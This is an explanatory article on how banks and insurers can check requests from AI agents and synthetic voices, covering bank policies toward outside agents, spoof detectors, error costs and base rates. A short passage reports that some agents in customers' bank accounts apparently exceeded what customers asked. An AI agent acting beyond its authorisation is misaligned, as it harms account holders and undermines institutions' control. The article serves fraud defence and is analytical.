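# Combining automated and human checks when AI agents act on real accounts

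## What has to be verified when software acts on an account

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person, such as logging in to a website, filling in a form, paying a bill or holding a telephone conversation. When the action concerns an account, an institution (a bank, insurer, merchant or public office) has to decide whether to carry it out. Institutions designed their checks on the assumption that whoever was at the keyboard or on the line was either the account holder or another human pretending to be the account holder. AI agents and programs that copy a person's voice break that assumption.

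The simplest case is an agent that works online. A woman tells her agent to pay the electricity bill, and the agent signs in to her bank with her password, finds the bill and pays it. Such products are already on the market. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions the brokerage Robinhood, which launched share trading by agents and a credit card for them in May 2026, and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets approved agents make card payments.

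An agent can also call an institution by phone. The same woman asks hers to call her insurer and give it her new address. The clerk who answers hears fluent synthetic speech, meaning speech that a machine has produced or altered. The agent may use a stock voice that came with it or a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, in this case the woman herself.

In the third situation, the caller is a criminal who has cloned a man's voice from a short clip in a video. He rings the man's bank and asks in that voice for a new password. A few seconds of speech are enough for a realistic copy, as Gerstner notes in *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026). *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) traces such abuse from synthetic speech that got past automatic voice checks to fraudsters who pose as trusted people and authorise large payments.

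The clerks at the insurer and the bank may get similar calls, in which a polite synthetic voice gives the customer's name, but the insurer should probably help and the bank certainly should not.

### Four questions

American Banker, a trade newspaper, held a panel on payment security at its conference in Orlando in June 2026. One of the speakers, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking work at the consulting firm Cognizant, said that banks need to confirm four things when an agent acts:

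1. Is this the right human?
2. Is the right agent acting for that human?
3. Does the agent have permission to act?
4. Did the customer mean the agent to do what it did?

She used the phrase "know your agent" for this, after the "know your customer" checks that banks already make on the people they serve.

An action can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose a man allows his agent to book flights for up to £500, and it books one to Birmingham, Alabama, when he wanted Birmingham, England. The man and the agent have been correctly identified, and the purchase is within the agent's permission, but it isn't what he intended. Or suppose a thief copies the access key that the man's agent uses and runs a different program with it. The man is real and did give permission, but he gave it to his own agent, not to the thief's program.

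A password can't reliably establish any of the four, because it shows only that whoever is signing in has the password. An agent that runs on the customer's phone, from the customer's internet address and with the customer's login, looks to the bank like the customer. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told the same panel that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. Athinathan also criticised systems that check identity only at login. An agent can sign in for a harmless purpose and move money 15 minutes later, which a login check would not catch.

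### What US banks reported in October 2026

On 22 October, four months after the panel, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a story for the news site Axios, that outside agents were working inside customers' accounts at major US banks. The customers had generally given the agents their own usernames and passwords, although most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts. Some agents had tried to do things that appeared to go beyond what the customer had asked, and some had contacted call centres. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue and got into the account.

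It is hard to say how common these incidents were, because Mills relied largely on people she did not name, and none of them gave a number. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions also needs some care, since a bank does not normally see what a customer told an agent and so can only guess that the agent departed from it. Many of the cases were probably ordinary. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills explained that they often amount to customers giving a password to an agent the bank has not vetted. Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents, but its spokesperson said the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Only the brokerage Charles Schwab had a count. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily tally of blocked agents and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking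 third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports dozens of blocks a week for Muse, the assistant that Meta launched in September.

The reports also use "unauthorised" in two ways. Axios applied it to agents that the bank had not approved. An unnamed person in the banking industry, quoted by Dunya News, said that a transaction cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Both uses are reasonable. A customer's agent can pay the customer's bill exactly as the customer wanted and still be unauthorised in the bank's sense. For checking requests, the useful definition is that a request is authorised if the account holder allowed it. Whether the bank's terms permit agents is a policy question that the bank can settle without checking anybody.

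In October, the largest banks mostly refused to let outside AI agents act on customers' accounts. Albu (2026) sets out the terms in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan Chase will keep outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for a payment authorised by an AI system. Schwab adopted a similar policy the same week, and BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) describes some of Canada's largest banks doing the same.

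Mills found that most banks had authorised read-only access or were moving towards it, which lets an agent see balances and transactions without changing them. Citi, for instance, lets customers share data with certain "open banking" providers, firms that fetch account information with the customer's consent. Budgeting programs such as Quicken have had read-only access for some time. Such access does not answer Athinathan's questions, but it makes a wrong answer much less harmful, because the worst a bad agent can do is learn things it should not know.

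Not all banks refuse agents. Private Banker International reported that Morgan Stanley is opening its stock-plan platforms to clients' agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to data. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* covers others that let agents in. Security is also not the only motive for keeping agents out. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that assistants could move idle cash out of checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the US, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. If JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo paid 3% on their interest-free deposits, it would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. A bank facing such a cost might block agents even if they all obeyed perfectly, so the blocks are poor evidence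 of how many agents misbehave.

### A synthetic voice and an unauthorised request

Online there is no voice to examine. On the telephone there is, and institutions have two kinds of program for examining it.

Speaker verification compares a caller's voice with a stored recording to decide whether both come from the same person. In the process Gerstner describes, the system enrols an account holder by turning a recording of their voice into a list of numbers that characterises it. When a caller later claims to be that person, the system makes a second list from the caller's speech and measures how close the two lists are.

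A spoof is synthetic, converted or replayed speech that somebody presents to pass as a genuine speaker. Converted speech is one person's speech that software has changed to sound like another person's. A spoof detector, which researchers usually call a "countermeasure", is a program that scores how likely a recording is to be a spoof. A separate program judges whether a recording sounds like a particular person, and *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes between the two tasks.

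The word "spoof" implies an intent to deceive, which cannot be detected from the sound alone. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), a survey by a professor of speech processing at Edinburgh, defines the detector's job as deciding whether a real person spoke or a machine produced the speech. King also gives an example of why that falls short. The term "voice cloning" probably comes from a project that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. If a man who has lost his speech to the disease rings his bank using a copy of his own voice, a good detector will correctly call the voice synthetic, even though he is the real customer.

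| | The account holder allowed the request | The account holder did not allow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human voice** | The account holder rings in person | A relative who knows the security answers rings and claims to be the account holder |
| **Synthetic voice** | The account holder's agent rings, or the account holder speaks through a synthetic voice | A criminal rings with a clone of the account holder's voice |

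The institution needs to know whether a request is authorised, and detecting a synthetic voice doesn't establish that. Even a flawless spoof detector would accept a dishonest relative speaking in their own voice and block an honest AI agent acting with the account holder's permission.

Whether a voice is synthetic has been a decent stand-in for whether the caller is authorized, but only because hardly any honest customers call through a machine. Under that condition, nearly every synthetic voice that claims to be a customer is a fraud, and refusing all of them does little harm. Much of the research assumes this. The scoring method in *a-DCF* (2024) allows for three kinds of caller: the true speaker, whom the system should accept, and human impostors and spoofs, both of which it should refuse. It has no category for a synthetic caller whom the system should accept. Gerstner, when testing how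 well a speaker verification model detects synthetic speech, explicitly excludes legitimate uses such as assistive technology for people who cannot speak. The assumption gets weaker with every customer who has an agent make the call, and checking for synthetic speech does not detect an unauthorized human caller, such as a relative.

In the other half of her work, Gerstner takes up the harder case, where the listener already knows that the speech is synthetic and wants to know who is behind it. Converted speech has a human "driver", the person whose talking controls the copied voice. She took recordings of 46 people, used software to convert each person's speech into copies of their own voice and all the others', and tested whether a program could recognise the driver by manner of speaking alone. The speaker verification model she began with responded mainly to how the voice sounded, so it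 needed further training on who was driving. Even a perfect version would not help with most agents, because an agent that reads out sentences written by a language model has no human driver to identify.

A voice check can address only one of Athinathan's four questions, whether the right human is involved, and only when a human is speaking. It cannot identify the agent, because thousands of agents may share a stock voice. It cannot establish permission, because a clone of the account holder's voice sounds the same whether she supplied it or a thief made it. A record of what she has allowed, known as a mandate, is better evidence of permission. A live, genuine account holder can best confirm what she intends, but even she can be deceived. Much of the fraud that Americans reported for 2024 came from impersonation and from scams in which, American Banker notes, customers approved the payments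 themselves.

### The names of the mistakes

Both programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which "accept" turns into "refuse". Any threshold will produce both false acceptances, where the system lets through something the institution should have refused, and false rejections, where it refuses something genuine. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and a looser one does the opposite. King calls it a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

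*t-DCF* (2018) explains why speaker verification needs a spoof detector beside it. In the worst case, an attacker's speech earns the same scores as the real speaker's. A threshold that refuses 2 in every 100 genuine calls will then refuse 2 in every 100 spoofs and let the other 98 in. Tightening it until it stops half of the spoofs would also turn away half of the genuine callers.

Speech papers call the two mistakes "misses" and "false alarms", but use the terms in the opposite way to ordinary usage. To a fraud team, a false alarm is an honest customer whom the system stopped, and a miss is a fraud that got through. In speech research, the system is trying to detect the genuine speaker, so a miss means it failed to recognise that speaker, and a false alarm means it accepted an impostor.

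| What happened | Plain name | In speech papers | In everyday fraud work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system refused a genuine caller | False rejection | Miss | False alarm |
| The system let an impostor or a spoof through | False acceptance | False alarm | Miss |

Papers on spoof detectors also use "miss rate" for the share of genuine recordings that a detector rejects and "false alarm rate" for the share of spoofs that it accepts. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), a paper on a public contest for these detectors, is one example. A manager who reads "5% false alarms" in a supplier's test results may expect the detector to reject one honest customer in twenty, when the figure may well mean that it accepts one spoof in twenty.

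Both rates must be read alongside the base rate, the share of all calls or requests that are spoofed or unauthorised. If an institution takes 100,000 calls, 20 of them spoofed, and its detector wrongly flags 1 in 100 genuine callers, it will flag about 1,000 genuine callers and at most 20 spoofs. At least 98 of every 100 alerts will therefore concern a genuine caller. The organisers of the ASVspoof contest made a similar assumption when scoring detectors, treating spoofs as rare and each undetected one as expensive. They combined the two error rates into a single detection cost, which weights each kind of error by its cost and by how common the calls are on which it can occur.

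## Setting a price on each kind of mistake

An institution that combines its error rates into a detection cost has to choose a weight for each kind of error, and those weights depend on what the caller is trying to do. A thief who uses a cloned voice to learn a customer's balance costs the bank very little, but if he uses it to send the customer's savings abroad, the bank or the customer may lose all of the money. The institution therefore starts by listing what people can do to an account, sorted by how much an unauthorised request would cost and how easily the institution could undo it.

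### Sorting the actions

| Action | Loss if the request was unauthorised | Can the institution undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a balance | Small, though it helps a thief choose a victim | No, but little is at stake |
| Paying a known payee | Usually small, since the money goes to somebody the account holder already pays | Usually, by asking the payee to return it |
| Adding a payee | None until a payment follows | Yes, if somebody notices in time |
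| Changing the registered telephone number | None directly, but security codes and callbacks now reach the thief | Yes, but the account holder may hear nothing |
| Large irrevocable transfer | The whole amount | No |

A mistake that can't be reversed doesn't always cause a large loss. Nobody can take back an account balance once a thief has heard it, but the disclosure alone does little harm. It isn't entirely harmless, though. Pindrop's *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), from a company that sells fraud detection to call centres, describes a ring that called a regional US bank hundreds of times a month to look up accounts and ask for balances, probably to sell the information to other criminals.

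A change of phone number looks harmless on the day, so a careless ranking of mistakes underrates it more than any other. In Pindrop's data for 2024, 39% of fraud calls were attempts to take over an account, and the callers often asked for new login details or a change of phone number, address or email. At one large US brokerage, a caller obtained password resets, used them to start wire transfers of tens of thousands of dollars, and then called repeatedly to press staff to release the transfers the firm had blocked.

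An institution should therefore price a preparatory step by what it makes possible. If a thief who controls the phone number can complete a $20,000 transfer half the time, a fraudulent change of number has an expected loss of $10,000, even though the change itself moves no money. The price should also reflect how often the bank can recover the money. A fraudulent $20,000 transfer has an expected loss of $2,000 if the bank recovers such transfers nine times in ten, and $20,000 if it can never recover them.

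The sorting has to come before anyone chooses a check, because otherwise no one can tell whether a check is good enough. Suppose a detector lets 3% of spoofs through. That hardly matters for balance enquiries, but for $20,000 transfers it means an expected loss of $600 per spoofing attempt. Some actions may need no voice check at all, and others may need more than any voice check can provide. The US banks that let outside agents read balances but not move money already rank actions crudely in this way.

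The cost of a false rejection depends on what happens to the caller next. Pindrop estimates that shortening identity checks by up to 26 seconds a call is worth about $4.1 million a year to a centre that takes 10 million calls, or 41 cents a call. At that rate, five minutes of extra questions would cost about $5 in staff time. Refusing the caller outright can cost far more, for instance if the customer is abroad and has no other way to reach their money.

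### From prices to one number

Call the cost of a false rejection *c_R* and the cost of a false acceptance *c_A*. Let *s* be the base rate of spoofs, or spoof rate for short, *R* the share of genuine callers that the system refuses, and *A* the share of spoofs that it accepts. The average cost of mistakes per call is then:

cost per call = *c_R* × (1 − *s*) × *R* + *c_A* × *s* × *A*

The first half is the price of a false rejection times how often one happens, and the second half does the same for false acceptances. Dividing everything by *c_A* × *s* changes the units but not the ranking of detectors or thresholds, and it gives the form that *ASVspoof 5* uses:

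detection cost = *β* × *R* + *A*, where *β* = (*c_R* / *c_A*) × (1 − *s*) / *s*

In these units, a system that accepts everyone has a cost of 1, because it refuses no genuine callers and accepts every spoof. A system that refuses everyone has a cost of *β*, so refusing everyone is the less costly mistake only if *β* is below 1.

The contest organisers set the cost of a false rejection at 1, the cost of a false acceptance at 10 and the spoof rate at 0.05. Out of 1,000 calls, 950 would be genuine and 50 would be spoofs. Rejecting every call would cost 950 and accepting every call would cost 500, which gives a *β* of 950 / 500 = 1.9.

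*β* also sets the threshold. Suppose the detector's score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the recording if the speech is genuine divided by its probability if the speech is spoofed. Expected cost is then lowest when the system accepts every recording that scores above −log *β*. With a *β* of 1.9, the system should refuse only when the recording is more than 1.9 times as probable if spoofed as if genuine.

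The prices in these two examples from the table are invented but plausible. For a balance enquiry, suppose a false rejection costs $5, a false acceptance costs $25, and 1 call in 1,000 is a spoof. Then *β* is (5 / 25) × 999, or about 200, so the system should refuse only recordings that are at least 200 times as probable under "spoof" as under "genuine". For a large irrevocable transfer, suppose a false rejection costs $20, a false acceptance costs $20,000, and 1 request in 100 is a spoof, because large transfers attract more thieves. Then *β* is (20 / 20,000) × 99, or about 0.099, so the system should accept only recordings that are at least about 10 times as probable under "genuine" as under "spoof".

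*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports how often several commercial detectors err at their default settings. A competitor of the detectors' makers wrote it, so its figures are only illustrative here. The last two columns apply the two values of *β* to three of the detectors. Lower is better, and the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Policy | Genuine callers refused | Spoofs accepted | Cost for a balance | Cost for a transfer |
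|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Refuse everyone | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0.099 |
| Corsound AI | 1.0% | 23.1% | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 107 | 0.089 |

For balance enquiries, all three detectors do worse than no detector. For the transfer, Reality Defender does slightly better than refusing everyone, but at a setting that would be unreasonable on ordinary calls. The other two do worse than refusing everyone. A buyer could improve all of these numbers by moving the thresholds, but no single setting would suit both actions.

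The same calculation applies to checks that don't involve voices. For an agent that works online, *s* becomes the share of requests that the account holder did not authorise, and *R* and *A* become the error rates of whatever check the institution uses. On the telephone, if 2% of legitimate calls come from authorised agents with synthetic voices, a flawless detector of synthetic speech refuses all of them, so *R* is 2%. For balance enquiries, those refusals alone give a cost of 4, four times the cost of accepting everyone.

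### Separating ordinary impostors from spoofs

The formula so far leaves out human impostors who use their own voices. The three-class version, *a-DCF*, adds a term for these ordinary impostors, whom speech researchers call "non-targets". As used in ASVspoof 5, it is:

a-DCF = *α* × *R* + (1 − *γ*) × *I* + *γ* × *A*

Here *I* is the share of ordinary impostors that the system accepts. The organisers assumed that of 10,000 callers, 9,405 are the true speaker, 95 are ordinary impostors and 500 are spoofs. They set the cost of refusing a true speaker at 1 and of accepting an impostor or a spoof at 10. Refusing everyone would cost 9,405. Accepting everyone would cost 5,950, made up of 950 for the impostors and 5,000 for the spoofs. The weight *α* is the ratio of these two totals, 9,405 / 5,950, or about 1.58. The weight *γ* is the spoofs' share of the cost of accepting everyone, 5,000 / 5,950,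 or about 0.84.

A system that refuses 1% of true speakers, accepts 2% of impostors and accepts 10% of spoofs has weighted errors of 0.016, 0.003 and 0.084, which total about 0.10. Halving the accepted spoofs would cut the total by 0.042, while stopping every ordinary impostor would cut it by only 0.003. These weights therefore give a developer far more reason to work on spoofs than on impostors.

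Setting the same price of 10 for both kinds of fraud is a choice, and the *a-DCF* paper acknowledges that an accidental impostor may do less damage than a fraudster with a synthetic voice. Speech researchers usually assume that ordinary impostors make no effort to deceive. Equal prices are still sensible at a bank, where a relative who knows the security answers is trying to deceive and can empty the account as thoroughly as a fraudster with a cloned voice. However, the assumption that there are more than five spoofs for every ordinary impostor needs evidence.

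### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector is right 94.5% of the time on genuine and spoofed calls alike, a figure taken from the reference detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a large listening study. If 100 of 100,000 calls are spoofs, it catches about 94 of them. It also flags 5.5% of the 99,900 genuine callers, or about 5,500 people, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are right. If 5,000 of the calls were spoofs, it would catch 4,725 and flag 5,225 genuine callers, and about 47% of its flags would be right.

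Better detectors help, but most of their flags can still be wrong when spoofs are rare. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), another paper from the same vendor, lists equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79% for leading commercial detectors on ASVspoof 5 data. At 0.38%, with 100 spoofs in 100,000 calls, a detector would flag about 380 genuine callers along with nearly all the spoofs, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right.

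Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, did the same arithmetic for a whole defence, counting attacks prevented instead of recordings classified. Their hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of honest interactions alone. When attacks make up 1% of interactions, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. That share falls to 8.3% when attacks make up 0.1% of interactions, and to 0.9% at 0.01%. When attacks are rare, nearly all the possible improvement in this share comes from interrupting fewer honest interactions. At 0.1%, leaving 99.9% of honest interactions alone would raise the share from 8.3% to 47.4%, while stopping every attack would raise it only to about 9%.

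A check can be worthwhile even if few of its flags are correct. In the first example, if each wrongly flagged caller costs $5 in extra questions, the 5,500 false flags cost about $27,500, or roughly $290 for each spoof caught. Spending that much is worthwhile to stop a $20,000 theft, but not to protect a balance worth $25 to the thief. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to a callback before a high-value transfer than when it blocks a routine call. They also suggest checking only high-value requests, since spoofs should be more common among them than among all calls.

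### How common spoofed calls are

Everything above depends on *s*, and nobody knows it well. According to the paper that introduced *t-DCF*, the cost function for paired detectors, there would be little need for research on spoofing attacks if anyone could reliably detect and count them. Most published figures for *s* come from companies that sell detectors.

Pindrop's figures are the most detailed. Across 79 customers in 2024, it found fraud of some kind in 1 of every 599 calls. The rate was 1 in 127 at retailers, 1 in 650 at banks and 1 in 4,359 at insurers. But frequency is a poor guide to cost. Retail frauds typically took $100 to $250 each, while the average exposure in an insurance case was 20 times that in banking, so the expected exposure per call was about three times as high at an insurer as at a bank.

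Pindrop flagged 0.94% of calls in 2024, or about 940 in 100,000, as "non-live", meaning synthetic speech or a replayed recording. But machine voices accounted for only 0.90% of confirmed fraud. Multiplying that by the fraud rate of 1 in 599 calls gives about 1.5 fraudulent machine-voice calls in 100,000.

Several things could explain the gap between flagged calls and confirmed fraud. Pindrop mentions customers with disabilities, people protecting their privacy, and a television playing in the background. Some flags will be fraud that nobody confirmed, and some will be errors. If the detector wrongly flags even 0.5% of genuine calls, more than half of the 0.94% are mistakes. The confirmed figure is too low, because it leaves out any clone good enough to fool everyone.

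Pindrop's figures also call for caution because its customers are not a random sample of call centres and the company profits from alarm. The 2025 report gives 0.33% as the share of synthetic voices in the last quarter of 2024 in one place, and as part of the full-year total in another. Its finding that machine voices were under 1% of confirmed fraud is easier to believe, since it doesn't help the company's sales.

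Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that "AI fraud" rose by 1,210% in 2025, but the term covers all non-live fraud, including replayed recordings, and the report doesn't give a share of calls. Machine voices were 1.95% of the fraud on calls that reached staff in the last quarter of 2024. By a rough estimate, if the growth began from there and call volumes held steady, 40 calls in 100,000 were machine-voice fraud by the end of 2025. That is roughly 25 times the 2024 average, but still less than a hundredth of the contest's 5%.

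With Pindrop's 2024 share and equal prices for both kinds of fraud, *γ* in the a-DCF falls from 0.84 to about 0.01, so nearly all the weight moves to callers with ordinary human voices. An institution that believed those numbers would spend most of its effort on passwords, security questions and staff procedures, and little on spoof detection. It would also have to keep tracking spoofing, which is growing.

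Other published figures are easy to mistake for a spoof rate:

- Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, put potentially fraudulent calls at about 1 in 750 banking calls. The figure covers all suspected fraud, not just cloned voices, and Goldstein runs a fraud-detection company.
- Three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year, according to Palmer (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*. Wilson (2026), in *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*, gives a lower figure for US financial institutions. Both count organisations, so a bank with one cloned call a year weighs as much as a bank with a thousand.
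- The credit bureau TransUnion found that 19.4% of outbound calls from businesses to US mobile customers were "spoofed" in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026). Here the word almost certainly refers to faked caller numbers, not faked voices, and the calls go to customers instead of coming from them.

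A source without a commercial interest would help. According to U.S. Bank's advice to businesses, the FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual Internet Crime Report in 2026. But that report compiles complaints from victims, which can't show what share of all calls were spoofs.

Until better figures are available, an institution should calculate its costs at several spoof rates, as Ho and colleagues recommend, and do so separately for each requested action. For the balance enquiry above, *β* is 200 at a spoof rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2,000 at 1 in 10,000, so at either rate the institution should almost never refuse on the voice alone. A better estimate of the spoof rate is worth paying for only if the decision changes within the plausible range.

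### Where the pricing goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to copy the ASVspoof contest's 5% spoof rate, a number with little support. In 2018, *t-DCF* tried spoof rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% in a banking example that it describes as hypothetical. The contest used 5%, with costs of 1 and 10, in 2019 and again in 2024. Two 2026 papers, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* and *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5*, still use these settings, which keeps their results comparable with older ones.

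A high assumed spoof rate also suits a contest because it makes differences between detectors easier to see. When the *t-DCF* researchers rescored earlier contest entries, the detectors looked nearly alike at 0.1% and differed more at higher rates. A bank, however, needs to know how much a detector would save it. On the 2015 contest data, adding a perfect spoof detector to a speaker verification system cut the total cost of errors by about 3% at a spoof rate of 0.1%, and by about 61% at 5%. A bank with a spoof rate of 0.1% would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit if it assumed 5%.

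The proportion of spoofs in a test set can mislead in the same way. About 80% of the recordings in the ASVspoof 5 test set for standalone detectors are spoofs, so a program that called everything a spoof would be right 80% of the time. With that proportion, about 98% of the 94.5% detector's flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% when 1 call in 1,000 is a spoof.

Another common mistake is to use one threshold for every action. If a bank applied the contest's *β* of 1.9 throughout, it would require only about a hundredth of the evidence it should before refusing a balance enquiry, and about a twentieth before accepting the large transfer. It would annoy customers by refusing low-risk requests too readily, and it would be too lax about large transfers.

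Even a carefully derived threshold works only if the detector's scores are accurate likelihood ratios, as the formula assumes. Converting raw scores into such ratios is called calibration. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on a new detector, warns that a program can separate genuine speech from spoofs well and still perform badly at a fixed threshold because it is poorly calibrated. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for building detectors, reports on a detector calibrated on ASVspoof 5 development recordings. At the fixed threshold, its detection cost was 0.047 on those recordings and 0.224 on the evaluation set, which contains different attacks. Without calibration, the cost was higher still, at 0.417. An advertised equal error rate doesn't reveal this problem, because whoever computes it picks the threshold after seeing the correct answers.

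Telephone lines add noise and compression, and Goldstein and Sattar report that many detectors lose accuracy there. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) concludes that operators should set thresholds for each setting and keep revising them, and should use detectors to trigger further checks, not as the main control on financial transactions. Cost also favors this approach, because sending a doubtful caller to a second check costs a few dollars, so operators can afford a strict threshold on the actions that need one.

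## Automatic checks on a caller's voice

The cost rules above compare a score with a threshold. For phone calls, that score usually comes from a speaker verification program and a spoof detector together. An institution has to decide how to combine the two and how far to trust the result.

### From a recording to a similarity score

Speaker verification compares the caller's speech with an enrolment recording. The institution can make this recording during a call, once staff have confirmed that they are speaking to the account holder. A neural network turns each recording into a voiceprint, a list of a few hundred numbers whose length doesn't depend on how long the person spoke.

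The network learns to do this by sorting clips by speaker. In *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrity recordings. They made faster and slower copies of the clips and treated each altered voice as a new person, which gave them 17,982 speakers. Training adjusts the network until it assigns most clips to the right speaker. This requires the numbers it computes just before the assignment to be similar for clips of the same person and different for clips of different people. Those numbers become the voiceprint, and the trained network can compute them for people outside the collection.

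A common way to compare two voiceprints is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two lists follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the entries in *a*. Suppose voiceprints had only three numbers and the account holder's was (2, 1, 2). A caller with (1, 2, 2) would score 8/9, or 0.89, and a caller with (2, −2, 1) would score 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would accept the first caller and refuse the second.

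### Why a matching voice is not enough

The organisers of the ASVspoof 5 contest gave entrants a speaker verification system of this kind. Its equal error rate against ordinary impostors was about 5%, so at that threshold it would refuse 1 genuine caller in 20 and accept 1 impostor in 20. *ASVspoof 5*, the organisers' 2024 paper, shows that spoofs raised the rate far above 5%. Without a spoof detector, the system scored 0.69 on the a-DCF, a weighted sum of the rates of refused customers, accepted impostors and accepted spoofs, on which a system that accepted everyone would score 1.

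A voiceprint check can accept a cloned voice because of how its network is trained. The network learns to produce voiceprints that depend on who is speaking and not on the words, the background noise or the telephone line. Nothing in the training makes it detect signs of synthetic speech, and a clone is designed to produce a voiceprint close to the account holder's.

A spoof detector doesn't need an enrolment recording. Its developers train it on recordings labelled as genuine or spoofed until its scores separate the two. The detector that Chen and colleagues used in their best entry starts from wav2vec 2.0, a network that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. This network produces a list of 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound, or about 200 lists for four seconds of speech. A smaller network then reduces the lists to one score.

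It is hard to know which traces of generated speech a detector uses, but Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) suggest some candidates in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Speech generators that minimise their average error tend towards an average voice, which blurs details that come from one person's vocal folds and throat. They may also use the wrong accent on rare words. Sun and colleagues expect cruder flaws in the sound to become less useful for detection as generators improve. People can also tune speech to defeat automatic checks, as contributors did for seven of the 16 attacks in the ASVspoof 5 test.

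### Combining the two programs

The simplest arrangement runs the speaker check and the spoof detector in sequence, so a caller has to pass both. Chen and colleagues checked the speaker first. A recording that failed got the lowest score available, and one that passed got the spoof detector's score. Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues ran the spoof detector first in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026).

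Running the checks in sequence lets staff see which one a caller failed, and the institution can replace one program without changing the other. However, false rejections accumulate. If each check refuses 5% of genuine callers and the refusals are unrelated, the two together refuse nearly 10%. A sequence also discards information, because a caller who barely passes both checks gets in as easily as one who passes both by a wide margin.

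Fusing the scores keeps that information by computing one number from both. Averaging them is the obvious method, but it works badly because the scores measure different things. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, start from expected cost instead. The system should accept a caller when refusing would cost more on average than accepting. If accepting an impostor and accepting a spoof cost the same, that condition leads to this score:

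combined score = −log[(1 − *ρ*) × e^(−*V*) + *ρ* × e^(−*D*)]

*V* is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the recording if the true speaker is calling divided by its probability if an ordinary impostor is calling. *D* is the same quantity with a spoof in place of the ordinary impostor. *ρ* is the share of spoofs among callers the system should refuse.

A good clone might have a *V* of 6 and a *D* of −4. The recording is then about 400 times as probable from the account holder as from an ordinary impostor, but about 55 times as probable from a spoof as from the account holder. The average of the two scores is +1, which mildly favours accepting. With *ρ* at 0.5, the formula gives −3.3, which strongly favours refusing, because a close voice match no longer cancels the evidence of a spoof. With *ρ* at 0.01, the same call scores +0.6. An institution's estimate of the spoof rate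 therefore affects the fused score as well as the threshold. When Kurnaz and colleagues fused the same two programs' scores on development recordings, averaging gave an a-DCF of 0.721 and the formula gave 0.366.

An institution could also train a single model to make the whole decision. If the model produces only one score, nobody can tell whether it refused a caller for having the wrong voice or a synthetic one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* with a model that gives separate outputs for the true speaker, another speaker and a spoof. They then convert the three outputs into one likelihood ratio, using base rates the institution supplies.

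On SpoofCeleb, a corpus of celebrity speech and imitations from 23 speech generators, this model had an a-DCF of 0.13, against 0.24 for an earlier single model built on the same network. On ASVspoof 5 it did no better than the earlier model, at 0.60 against 0.59. Tan and colleagues also lowered the assumed spoof rate from 5% to 0.5%. Adjusting the model to the new rate, without retraining, reduced the a-DCF from 0.92 to 0.86, which is still close to the a-DCF from accepting everyone.

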